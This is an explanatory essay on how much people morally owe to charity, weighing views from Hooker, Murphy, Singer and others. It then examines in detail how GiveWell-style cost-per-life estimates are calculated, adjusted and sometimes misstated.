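Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that demanding rules are so hard to teach. Novice Buddhists learn that no lasting self exists, and whole societies have accepted human sacrifice as a duty. If people can learn to believe such things, they might also learn to give far more than Hooker expects. These examples show that people can accept very demanding rules, but they don't show that most people would keep following a rule to give away most of their income.

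Critics have also argued that the two theories recommend the same acts, because the best rule against lying would be "don't lie unless lying does more good". Hooker replies that people would stop trusting one another if they knew everyone accepted such exceptions, so the simpler rule has better results.

### Is 10% a Kantian rule?

Scott Alexander often asks his critics whether they give 10% of their income. One of his readers objected that this is a Kantian rule inside a consequentialist outlook. A consequentialist should think the right amount depends on a person's circumstances and on what others are giving, but Alexander seems to ask the same of everyone. Another complained that Alexander has no reason to choose 10% over 1%, 5% or 50%, and so can't show that someone who gives 5% is giving too little.

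Alexander might not mind the comparison with Kant. In *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014), he writes that he used to think Kant was silly for following rules even if they ruined everything, but had begun to suspect that he had missed something. He doesn't need Kant to defend the 10%, though. In *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, he writes that people would go crazy if they devoted all their time and money to others, and would probably forget to help if they waited until they felt like it, so they need some fixed amount in between, and 10% is the traditional one.

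The 10% figure for giving is a convention, like a speed limit. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, but a definite limit makes it easier for drivers to avoid dangerous speeds. Act consequentialists can accept such conventions because nearly all of them think people will do more good by following sensible rules than by calculating the results of every act. A Kantian might insist on 10% regardless of circumstances, but someone who treats it as a convention can let a person with heavy debts give less and expect a millionaire to give more.

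Whether it is the best convention depends on how people respond to it. Suppose that out of 1,000 people with equal incomes, 150 would agree to give 1%, 20 would agree to give 10%, and one would agree to give half. Asking for 1% would then raise 1.5 times one person's income, asking for 10% would raise twice that income, and asking for half would raise half of it. With different numbers, asking for 5% could raise the most. In *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer proposes that financially comfortable people give roughly 5%, because he thinks we should publicly ask for whatever level will raise the most money.

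Singer openly admits that his public standard falls far short of what his argument requires. Some readers think it is dishonest to ask for less than people owe, but it would be dishonest only if he hid the difference. He also thinks people can't use the lower standard to excuse themselves. If we set a standard low because most people would ignore a higher one, someone able to meet the higher one still has the same reasons to do so.

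In *Giving isn't demanding*, MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018) defend a "very weak principle of sacrifice", which is that most middle-class people in affluent countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. They argue that nobody can object that this is too demanding, because the sacrifice is so small. That is probably true for most of the people they have in mind, but income is a crude measure of what someone can afford. A tenant who supports two children and a retired homeowner with large savings may have the same income, but giving away 10% of it will be much harder for the tenant.

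### Murphy's fair share

If everyone who could afford it gave 10%, each person might need to give much less. Liam Murphy, a philosopher at New York University, thinks helping others is a collective task, so people owe only the share that would fall to them if everyone did their part. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that people who complain about extreme moral demands are doing little more than defending the status quo. He thinks the real fault of utilitarianism is that it unfairly burdens those who comply with it when others don't.

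Peter Singer works out what such a share might be. He cites an estimate that it would take about $80 billion a year to raise everyone above the extreme poverty line, which was then $1.90 a day. Since this leaves out the cost of delivering the money, he uses $130 billion, which comes to $130 each for a billion affluent people. Murphy would ask each person for $130 even if others didn't pay, whereas making up the difference would take $1,300 each if only one in ten paid and $13,000 each if only one in a hundred did.

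Philosophers disagree about whether it is unfair to ask people to make up for what others fail to do. Murphy thinks it isn't unfair in the ordinary sense, because the principle asks the same of everyone. Keith Horton disagrees in *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011), comparing the demand to that of a prison warden who promises prisoners extra food for a month's extra work and then demands a second month. Cheating every prisoner equally doesn't excuse the warden. Horton thinks it is also unfair to make some people do work that all should share, even under a rule that applies to everyone. His argument strengthens Murphy's complaint but not the conclusion Murphy draws from it, since people sometimes ought to accept unfair treatment.

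### Two bystanders and two children

Horton tests Murphy's view on a case with two bystanders, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Either could save a child with little sacrifice. If both do their part, each saves one. Jane saves a child, but John walks off. Murphy accepts that his view doesn't require Jane to go back for the other child.

To make this easier to accept, he says that someone who refused to go back would have an "appalling character" and that the rest of us might well shun her. Peter Singer finds this inadequate because, besides having a bad character, Jane would have let a child die whom she could easily have saved.

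In Singer's own version, ten adults see ten children drowning. Five of the adults save one child each, and the other five walk away. He points out that, on the fair-share view, it would be better for the remaining children if those five had been rocks, because each rescuer's share would then have been two children. It is hard to believe that a child can lose his claim to rescue because someone who was never going to help him was also there.

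The blog post *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) points out that fairness also favors the children. If Jane shouldn't have to suffer for John's failure, neither should the child, who would suffer far more. Jane can also do something about the unfairness afterwards, perhaps by telling people what John did or demanding that he pay for her ruined clothes, but the child will have no such chance if she doesn't help.

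Horton answers that unfairness counts for more when the sacrifice is larger. Jane has only a weak complaint about getting wet twice, and a life easily outweighs it. She would have a much stronger one if she had to give up her career because thousands of people like John kept walking away. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who shares Murphy's view, says he can't have a duty to "derail my life" to make up for others. Singer grants that fairness may matter in such cases, but adds that most of us could do a lot more than we do now without derailing our lives.

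Hooker's rule has a similar implication. Hooker and Fletcher write that it doesn't limit what people owe to what they would owe if everyone helped, so Jane must save the other child unless she has already made very large sacrifices. They criticize a rival version by the philosopher Michael Ridge, who chooses the rules with the best average results across every level of acceptance. They think his rules would require people to do more as fewer others helped, until someone in a world like ours had to make enormous sacrifices.

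### When morality asks too much

The demandingness objection is that a moral theory demands too much of people. Philosophers most often raise it against act consequentialism, on which a person should keep giving until another gift would harm her more than it helped others. Sauchelli distinguishes two complaints that people often treat as one. The first is that a theory requires people to be impartial, such as by forbidding a mother to favour her own son. The second is that a theory requires people always to do the most good they can, even if it lets them give more weight to their own family's interests.

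He also notes that a theory can harm people through what it permits. If morality lets the woman keep $4,100 that would have saved a child, the child dies. People who think only about what morality requires of donors can easily overlook this. It doesn't show that the woman must give everything away, but anyone who calls a demand too great should compare it with what happens to other people if she refuses.

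Peter Singer compares three philosophers who set limits:

- Richard Miller thinks we should give until giving more would seriously risk making our lives worse. He would allow an occasional stylish item of clothing.
- Garrett Cullity thinks we may keep what we need for goods that truly improve a life, such as friendship or music, but should usually choose a cheaper way of getting them if it is nearly as good.
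- Hooker thinks our sacrifices should add up to a significant cost.

All three think it is wrong for affluent people to give nothing.

Any limit on the total sacrifice required of a person leads to an awkward case. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) takes the case from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Alice has given so much to charity that she has reached the limit, and then she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving him would only muddy her clothes, but Hooker's limit seems to permit her to walk on.

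Woollard's solution is to separate two duties. We have a duty to contribute regularly to needs that never end, and another to make large sacrifices in the rare emergencies that involve us personally, perhaps because we are nearby or nobody else can help. Alice may have done enough under the first duty, but she still has to save the child. Woollard admits that being nearby doesn't matter in itself, but she thinks we need some way to pick out a small number of emergencies, or other people's needs would leave us with no control over our own lives. This explains why Alice can't walk past the pond, but not how much she should give to charity.

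### Allowed to do nothing, but not to do less

If there are limits to what morality demands, people can do more than it requires. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Joe Horton found a puzzle about them, which Theron Pummer discusses in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). In the puzzle, two children are about to die, and you can do nothing, lose both arms saving one of them, or lose both arms saving both.

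It seems that you may save neither child, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice. But it also seems wrong to save only one child when you could save both at the same sacrifice. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains that only keeping your arms could justify letting a child die, and if you save one child, you have already given them up. If saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than one, which would be a terrible thing to tell someone who was about to save a child.

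On Horton's solution, your duty depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use your arms as an excuse and ought to save both. If you aren't willing, you may do nothing. Pummer points out that nobody could then go beyond duty by making a sacrifice to help others, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it. The solution would also be easier on selfish people. If two people both keep their arms, only the one who had been willing to give them up has acted wrongly.

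Pummer instead rejects the step from "saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "you ought to save neither rather than one". He imagines two buttons, each of which would drop you into red-hot coals. The first would save a hundred children, and the second would save the same hundred children and another child's foot. You may refuse to press either. Pressing the first would be wrong because it would needlessly let a child lose a foot, but it would be absurd to conclude that anyone who won't save the foot should let a hundred children die. Pummer thinks that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may still do the next best.

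This seems right, and it applies to ordinary giving. Suppose a donor has already given as much as morality requires and is thinking of giving another $8,200. The money could save two children through a malaria charity, or one through a less efficient charity that she likes no better. She may keep the money, but if she gives it, she ought to choose the malaria charity. If she chooses the other one, she has still saved a child, and nobody should tell her that she would have done better to keep the money.

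### Several answers for one income

On Murphy's view, the share owed by the woman who earns $60,000 depends on what the whole task would cost. Singer's $130 billion is about 0.26% of the income of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the same percentage of her income is about $157. Her share would be larger for the United Nations' much broader development goals, which range from ending hunger to clean energy. The Economist estimated that these would cost $2–3 trillion a year, which is about 4–6% of the OECD's income, or $2,400–3,600 for her.

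For act consequentialism, we assume that she could live on $20,000 and keep her job, and that spending less would do more harm than good. The table leaves out taxes and uses the estimate of $4,100 per life.

| View | What she should give each year | What that could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy, if the task is to end extreme poverty | About $157 | One life saved every 26 years |
| Peter Singer's public standard, 1% at her income | $600 | One life every 7 years |
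| Murphy, if the task is to meet the UN goals | $2,400–3,600 | One life every 14 to 20 months |
| MacAskill and colleagues | At least $6,000 | About three lives every two years |
| Hooker's rule | No exact figure, but a significant total over her lifetime | Depends on the total |
| Act consequentialism | About $40,000 | Nearly ten lives a year |

Singer asks Americans who earn between $40,000 and $81,000 to give only 1% of their income, and he asks more of people who earn more. The $600 is what he would ask of people like her, and the $40,000 is roughly what she would give if she did everything she could. Act consequentialists could also use his standard in public, so the two figures don't really conflict.

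Even if the task is meeting the broader UN goals, Murphy's view requires less than 10%. Someone who defends 10% as a fair share would therefore have to show that affluent people share an even larger task. The 10% figure is easier to defend on the grounds that most people with her income could spare $6,000, and that a round number helps them keep giving it.

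## What a cost-per-life figure measures

Someone who can spare $6,000 a year could pay for about 1,000 bednets, which GiveWell would expect to prevent about one death. A charity could describe the gift as $6 for a net or as several thousand dollars for a life.

A cost per life saved is an estimate of the money spent for each death the spending prevents. Researchers can count the money spent and the bed nets distributed, but they can't count deaths that didn't happen, so they have to calculate that number.

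### Why a $6 net does not save a life for $6

GiveWell (2021) distinguishes outputs, such as nets delivered, from outcomes, such as deaths averted. Its latest average cost-per-life figures for its four top charities date from November 2025 and cover grants made from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme and charity | Cost per output | Cost per life saved | Outputs per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium) | $7 per child | $4,000 | About 570 |
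| Bednets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $6 per net | $5,500 | About 920 |
| Vitamin A supplements (Helen Keller Intl) | $2 per child | $3,500 | About 1,750 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination (New Incentives) | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 | About 31 |

The last column divides one cost by the other, and it is approximate because GiveWell rounds costs per life up to the next $500.

Most people who sleep under those 920 nets would have survived without them. Many would never have caught malaria, and most of those who caught it would have recovered. GiveWell (2021), in an earlier version of the same guide, adds that nets develop holes, that some mosquitoes resist the insecticide, and that some families don't use their nets or leave gaps around the bed. Mosquitoes also bite people who haven't gone to bed yet. Someone else might have supplied the nets if the charity hadn't.

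Vaccination looks much less wasteful in the table partly because GiveWell counts only infants who would otherwise have missed their vaccines. If it counted every baby whose parents took the cash, the cost per baby would fall and the number of babies per life saved would rise, but the cost per life saved would stay the same.

These averages combine very different places. GiveWell's list of its 2024 grants puts vitamin A at $953 per life saved in Niger and $17,271 in Côte d'Ivoire. Reaching a child costs $1.40 in Niger and $3.66 in Côte d'Ivoire, but most of the gap comes from the number of children the charity has to reach to prevent one death, about 680 in Niger and 4,700 in Côte d'Ivoire.

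Figures also go out of date. Giving What We Can's *Malaria Consortium* gives about $5,000 per life for the malaria medicine, which was GiveWell's average for 2021. More recent grants give some idea of current costs. In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each. GiveWell (2026) also expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save 86,000 lives, at about $5,000 each. This isn't an update of the four averages, because 71% of that money went to programmes other than those in the table, according to GiveWell's metrics report, and some of it paid for things like research.

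### The Nigeria calculation

GiveWell (2024) shows how it reached a figure of $3,000 per life for one grant to Malaria Consortium in Nigeria. In the months when malaria is most common, health workers go from door to door giving young children medicine that prevents it. GiveWell follows a $3,000 gift through six steps:

1. Delivering one monthly course costs about $1.37, so the gift pays for about 2,189 courses.
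2. Each child gets 4.4 courses on average, because the season lasts four months in some states and five in others. The gift therefore protects about 498 children, at about $6 each.
3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year among these 498 and the older children who live around them.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
5. The medicine prevents 46% of the deaths in the season, or 1.3.
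6. The gift leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. After allowing for this, GiveWell credits the gift with saving 1.0 life.

The medicine therefore prevents 0.70 × 0.46, or about 32%, of a year's malaria deaths. Leaving out the last step for now, we can work backwards from the price to see how dangerous malaria has to be for the figure to make sense:

cost per life = cost per child / (yearly death rate × 0.32)

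$3,000 = $6 / (yearly death rate × 0.32)

The death rate comes to about 0.0062, or 6 children in every 1,000 each year. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) puts the rate for children under five at 3 to 7 per 1,000, depending on the place, so this estimate is plausible but towards the top of the range.

The full calculation seems to require a higher death rate, because the gift has to prevent 1.3 deaths before the last step. Dividing 4.1 deaths by 498 children gives 8 per 1,000, which is outside GiveWell's range. But some of the 4.1 are older children, who don't get the medicine and benefit only from there being less malaria around them. That is probably also why the reduction is only 46%, since GiveWell thinks the medicine cuts malaria deaths by 79% among children who take it. If we attribute all 1.3 averted deaths to the 498 treated children and use the 79%, the death rate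 is about 4.7 per 1,000, well within the range.

The arithmetic is consistent, but a donor still has to accept what GiveWell counts as a malaria death. GiveWell assumes that for every child who dies of malaria itself, malaria leads to another 0.75 deaths from other causes, for example by weakening children. If GiveWell didn't count these indirect deaths, the cost per life saved in the Nigerian example would be $5,250 instead of $3,000.

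### What other funders would have done

The last step of the Nigerian calculation deals with funging, which happens when a donation displaces other funders' money. If a health ministry or another foundation would have paid for the medicine anyway, the donation in effect pays for whatever that funder does with the money it saves.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone else would have paid, and that they would use the freed money for something half as good. The gift's effect is 1.3 lives before funging and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.65, or about 1.04 lives, after it. Both assumptions are invented, but they lead to roughly GiveWell's answer. If the freed money did nothing useful, the effect would fall to 0.78 lives. If it did just as much good elsewhere, the effect would stay at 1.3 lives.

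Accounting for what other funders would do can raise the cost per life a lot. GiveWell estimates a 10% to 65% chance, depending on the place, that another funder would pay for malaria medicine if GiveWell didn't. In Burkina Faso, it estimates that preventing a young child's death costs about $1,500 before any adjustments. Adjusting for this chance alone lowers the programme's estimated value by 43%, which raises the cost to about $2,600.

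GiveWell's grant for nets in Congo will help distribute 92 million nets at $3 each. GiveWell thinks people would have received half of them anyway, so by its estimate the grant adds 46 million nets at $6 each. A charity that took credit for all 92 million, and assumed that each did as much good as the extra ones, could claim to save about 134,000 lives at $2,100 each, instead of GiveWell's 67,000 at $4,100.

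Donors can also displace GiveWell's own money. In GiveWell's example, someone donates $50 for a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was already planning to fund in full. GiveWell then needs to spend $50 less on vitamin A and can spend that money on nets, so the donation has in effect bought nets. GiveWell's averages don't include this effect because they describe its grants rather than individual donations.

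### The average dollar and the next one

Average cost-effectiveness is the total good a programme does divided by all the money it receives. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good the next dollar would do, which is what a new donor needs to know.

GiveWell illustrates the difference with a charity that distributes nets in two areas. It can spend $1 million where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and another $2 million where malaria is less common, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but if the charity already has its first $1 million, the next donor's money goes to the second area, where saving a life costs $8,000.

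GiveWell compares grants that do different kinds of good by measuring them against a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people. In 2025 it generally considered only grants that it expected to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. GiveWell estimates that the money it spent that year averaged 16 times the benchmark, so a grant at the minimum would be expected to do about half as much good per dollar as the average. In May 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum from 8 to 6, explaining that it can accept less cost-effective programmes when it expects to have more money.

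On 30 November Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion for programmes that GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that more funding "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness" of GiveWell's grants. He still expects GiveWell to find far more good programmes than it can pay for.

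GiveWell publishes past averages because the marginal figure would keep changing as money came in. This is reasonable for a public web page, but a new gift will probably save somewhat fewer lives than the averages suggest. The same is true of Singer's $4,100, which is an average over many years of grants.

### A life that nobody can point to

A $3,000 gift gives 498 Nigerian children a slightly better chance of surviving the year, rather than saving one particular child. The improved chances add up to one expected death averted, which researchers call a statistical life.

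Suppose GiveWell's estimate is exactly right, so each child has a 1 in 498 chance of being saved by the gift, and suppose these chances are independent. The probability that the gift saves nobody is (497/498)^498, or about 37%. The gift has about the same chance of saving exactly one child, and a 26% chance of saving two or more. If 1,000 people each gave $3,000, about 370 of them would save nobody, but the group would save about 1,000 children.

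Smaller gifts work the same way. Someone who gives $300 protects about 50 children and has roughly a 10% chance of preventing a death. About one in ten gifts of that size saves a child who would have died, and the rest save nobody.

So a charity that tells someone her $3,000 "saved a child" is turning an average into a fact about her.

### Moral weights

The cost of averting a death is mostly a question of fact, but choosing between averting a death and doing another kind of good is also a question of ethics. In 2017 GiveWell estimated that it cost about $7,000 to prevent a young child's death with malaria nets and about $1,200 to double a poor household's consumption for a year with cash. A donor could therefore help nearly six households for the cost of preventing one death, but she couldn't learn which is better from any study of malaria.

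GiveWell (2017) quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who was asked whether nets or cash were the better use of money. She answered that an experiment can show how many infections nets prevent, but that comparing someone's health with a new roof requires a judgement she was "not prepared to make". GiveWell replies that anyone who gives to one charity rather than another has made that judgement, whether or not they have thought about it.

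GiveWell expresses its judgements as moral weights, which set how much one kind of benefit counts against another. GiveWell (2025) gives a weight of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing a death gets 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Sparing a child a lifetime of disability from clubfoot, a deformity that makes walking difficult, gets 30.

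It gives readers a choice of three things that all cost the same: doubling the income of six very poor households for a year, correcting clubfoot in five children, or preventing one child from dying of malaria. Under GiveWell's weights, the cash is worth about 30 points if each household has five members, the clubfoot treatment 150, and the child's life 127 to 134, depending on age. Correcting clubfoot in five children therefore counts as slightly more good than saving one child's life. Many donors would disagree without being wrong about any medical facts.

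The weights have changed as GiveWell has asked different people. In early 2019 they came from its staff, who assigned 48 to preventing a child's death and 85 to preventing an adult's. GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents put more weight on preventing deaths relative to raising incomes than the staff had, and they valued young children's lives much more than adults'. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. In 2020 it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on how they valued preventing deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust the weights by age.

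Surveying the people the money is meant to help seems better than relying on office staff in a rich country, but some of their answers cannot be turned into a number like 100. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that many respondents rejected the idea of putting a price on a life, and that a substantial share chose to save one more life however many people would get cash instead. GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory and commissioned new surveys in 2025.

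How much the weights matter depends on the comparison. By GiveWell's calculation, the 2020 changes raised the value of its malaria and vitamin A charities, compared with cash, by only 4% to 13%. But in 2017, GiveWell replaced its staff's weights with ones closer to those governments use. HIV drugs then fell from about twice as good as cash to about half as good, while nets rose from about three times as good to about four. HIV drugs fell because they mostly save adults, whose lives the staff had valued more highly.

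Even a plain cost per life involves a moral choice, because it counts every death as equally bad. Suppose one charity prevents newborns' deaths for $4,000 each and another prevents five-year-olds' deaths for the same price. Their cost per life is identical, but on GiveWell's weights the second does 60% more good.

### A death averted and something equally good

Once we have moral weights, we can express any benefit as a number of lives saved. This helps us compare charities but can easily mislead donors, because "equivalent to saving a life" doesn't mean that anybody would otherwise have died.

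GiveWell's cash benchmark produces about 0.003 points of value per dollar, so doubling one person's consumption for a year, which is worth one point, costs about $330. GiveWell assigns 127 points to saving the life of a child aged one to four, so by its weights about $42,000 of cash would do as much good. The benchmark counts only what the recipients can buy, so the $42,000 pays for one "life saved equivalent" without averting any deaths. A grant that just meets GiveWell's current minimum of 6 times the benchmark, and only saves children of that age, would cost about $7,100 per life.

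Most life-saving programmes also do other good. GiveWell estimates that 80% of the modelled benefit of malaria medicine in Burkina Faso comes from saving young children, and most of the rest comes from the higher incomes that children who avoid malaria may earn as adults. Suppose a programme averts a death for every $4,000, and this accounts for 80% of the good it does. Each $4,000 then does as much good as saving 1.25 lives, so the cost per equivalent life saved is $3,200. Both figures describe the same programme, but a charity that wants to look cost-effective will prefer the lower one.

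Even careful writers confuse the cost per death averted with the cost per "life saved equivalent". The blog post *How Much Money Saves A Life?* described GiveWell's figure of $3,000 to $5,000 as a cost per life saved equivalent. A reader checked GiveWell's spreadsheet and found that it counted only actual deaths averted, and the blogger added a correction. The mistake is understandable because GiveWell used a "lives saved equivalent" in its earlier years.

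### Slogans and surprisingly low figures

In one study that the same blog post cites, people guessed on average that the typical charity working in poor countries could save a life for $488. Charities have encouraged such guesses. GiveWell (2017) reprints a passage from Singer's *The Life You Can Save* about Nothing But Nets, an American campaign which advertised that a $10 net can save a life. This is true, though any one net is unlikely to save a life. But the campaign also wrote, "If you give $100 to Nothing But Nets, you've saved ten lives", which would be true only if every net went to someone who would have died without it.

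The economist Jeffrey Sachs made a more serious estimate, assuming that every 100 nets would save one child a year and that a net would last five years. At $10 per net, $1,000 would then save five children, at $200 each. Singer pointed out that this leaves out how many of the delivered nets people use. Sachs's assumptions imply 20 nets per life saved, while GiveWell's averages imply about 920. Malaria also kills fewer people now than when Sachs made his estimate, so some of the difference reflects progress rather than a mistake.

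Other low figures are harder to dismiss. In May 2025 Bill Gates told the New York Times, "Normally we're saving lives for $2,000 or $3,000", and added that his foundation was now doing it for less. A reader asked on the effective altruism forum, in *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, how this could be true when it costs GiveWell's best charities $3,500 to $5,500 to save a life.

Gates and GiveWell could both be right because they may be describing different grants. GiveWell has paid less than $1,000 per life for vitamin A in Niger, and in 2020 it estimated that malaria medicine would save lives for $2,000 each in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad. The reader suspected that Gates was thinking of cuts in American aid. Such cuts can make lives cheaper to save, because they leave good programmes unfunded and make it less likely that another funder would have stepped in.

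Cost-per-life figures may also differ because funders and charities count differently. A funder that ignores how its grants change other funders' spending (funging) could honestly put the nets in Congo at $2,100 per life. A funder that counts only its own spending will report a lower cost than one that includes what its partners spend. Development Media International, which broadcasts health advice on the radio, estimates that it saves lives for $675 each. One commenter on the forum noted that its campaigns send more patients to clinics, which must pay to treat them. Another thought the charity overestimated how much those extra visits help.

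Fundraising can produce even lower figures. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to a group that persuades other people to donate $5,500 for nets. If those people wouldn't have given otherwise, the donor's $1,000 has saved a life. The people who gave the $5,500 can also truthfully say they saved that life, so adding the two claims together counts it twice.

Gates didn't explain his calculation, so we can't tell which of these differences accounts for his figure. Even if he is right about his foundation's grants, an ordinary donor may not be able to save a life for the same price, because his foundation may already have funded the cheapest programmes it found.

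## How wrong a cost-per-life figure can be

Gates's figure for the cost of saving a life was roughly half of GiveWell's, and both may be right because funders count in different ways. Mistakes can make a far bigger difference. In 2011 GiveWell found that a widely cited estimate had overstated the cost-effectiveness of deworming, a cheap treatment for intestinal worms, by a factor of about 100.

### Five errors in one estimate

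The estimate came from DCP2, a major report on health in developing countries that the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies produced, largely with Gates Foundation money. It put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. This made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in the report. Journal articles and charity evaluators, including GiveWell, repeated the figure.

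GiveWell's staff became suspicious because the figure didn't fit what they knew about the treatment. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* recounts how they corresponded with six scholars over several months before they obtained the spreadsheet behind it. Nearly all the benefit came from curing one symptom of one worm, a mild mental impairment in children. Three mistakes had inflated it:

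- The calculation counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only 5% did. This made it 20 times too common.
- It took the number of cases among a million children and applied it to about 209,000 children, which made the impairment nearly five times too common again.
- An official table had swapped the severity scores of two symptoms, so the impairment counted as about half as bad as death. The right score was 19 times lower.

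Multiplied together, these mistakes made the estimated benefit of curing this symptom about 1,850 times too large. The total was off by less because the errors inflated deworming's other benefits less. After correcting all five errors they found, GiveWell's staff got $326.43 per DALY. They thought this was too harsh, and their best guess was $30 to $80, or 9 to 23 times the published figure.

A quick comparison with the official figures would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet implied that schoolchildren in Latin America lost 11.2 million healthy years annually to this one symptom, while the official total for all the worm's effects on them was 31,000. The chapter had 18 authors, including many leading experts on worms, and none of them seems to have made the comparison. GiveWell's staff also missed one of the five errors at first.

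Usually nobody knows how far errors like these shift a figure until someone finds them. An uncertainty range around $3.41 would not have helped, because nobody would have made it wide enough to include $326.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can mislead donors even if nobody has made a mistake of this kind. Suppose every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A donor who picks the charity with the best estimate should still expect it to do less good than estimated, because an error in its favour probably helped it come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

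Suppose three charities are equally good and the estimate for each has an independent random error. The highest estimate will on average be too high by 0.85 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error. If each charity saves a life for $5,000 and a typical error in the number of lives saved per dollar is 20%, the top-rated charity will on average look about 17% better than it is, so a donor will expect to pay about $4,270 per life. The average overestimate grows with the number of charities, reaching about 2.5 standard deviations for the top-rated of 100 equally good ones.

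The curse is weaker when the options really differ in value. If the best option beats the second by one standard deviation, and the second beats the third by as much, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time. With gaps three times as large, the disappointment almost disappears. The 2006 paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. A consultant noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction showing that the curse was considerably worse than they had thought.

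*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who had studied the problem independently, points out that if all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the person choosing it only expects too much from it. But if some estimates are much rougher than others, the roughest are the most likely to be far off. A donor who compares well-studied bednets with a speculative new programme could therefore choose the wrong one.

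### Shrinking an estimate

Holden Karnofsky made a similar case in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. Karnofsky thought many effective altruists were choosing charities by their estimated value alone, regardless of how much evidence supported the estimate. He argued that, by their method, someone should let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if she guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

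His remedy is shrinkage, moving an estimate towards what is typical, and further the less reliable the estimate is. The website BeerAdvocate did this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, while one with 100 scored 4.88.

Charities don't have numbers of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general formula. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. It needs a prior, which is a view of how good charities of this type tend to be before looking at the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then:

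adjusted value = (T/p² + E/e²) / (1/p² + 1/e²)

Here T is the typical value, E is the estimate, and p and e are the standard deviations of the prior and the error.

Charities can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to logarithms. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a typical charity has the value 0 and one that is 10 times as good has the value 1. Suppose an estimate puts a charity at 10 times as good as typical. If the estimate's error is as wide as the prior, the two get equal weight and the adjusted value is 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. The adjusted estimate is therefore that the charity is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as good as typical.

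| Width of the error compared with the prior | Weight on the estimate | What "10 times better" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 4/5 | 6.3 times |
| Equally wide | 1/2 | 3.2 times |
| Twice as wide | 1/5 | 1.6 times |
| Four times as wide | 1/17 | 1.1 times |

Each adjusted value is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. The adjustment can change which charity ranks first. A charity estimated to be 4 times as good as typical, with an error half as wide as the prior, adjusts to 3.0 times. That puts it above the "10 times better" charity, whose error is twice as wide as the prior.

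Choosing the prior is the hard part. A commenter, David Barry, started from a published estimate that implied one type of deworming charity could save a life for about $100, and assumed this figure was in the top 5%. A typical charity of this type would then save a life for about $260 if nearly all of them lie within a tenfold range, or about $4,500 if they are spread over a range of 10,000 to one. Karnofsky accepted that priors are debatable. He thought people usually do better to rely on informed intuition than on a formal calculation, but admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to.

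Toby Ord agreed with shrinkage but not with using a normal prior everywhere, a disagreement that matters most for extreme claims. Karnofsky imagined a stranger who threatens to do enormous harm unless you hand over $10. If typical actions average 0 in value with a spread of 1, and the stranger's claim has a value of X with an error of the same size, the formula shrinks the claim to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so under the formula bigger threats deserve less attention. Ord thought a normal prior was wrong in such cases. A prior that leaves more room for extreme outcomes would shrink the largest claims much less, so the formula can't settle whether to trust estimates of the value of preventing human extinction. For ordinary health programmes, Ord considered a normal prior on the logarithmic scale a very useful approximation.

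### How GiveWell handles uncertainty

GiveWell adjusts for doubts about the individual inputs to a calculation rather than the final answer. For example, one trial found that deworming children raised their income as adults by 10%. Nobody had replicated this, and the trial found much smaller effects on things like years of schooling, so GiveWell counts only 13% of the effect, a 1.3% rise in income. It takes the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because they were well run and agreed with one another.

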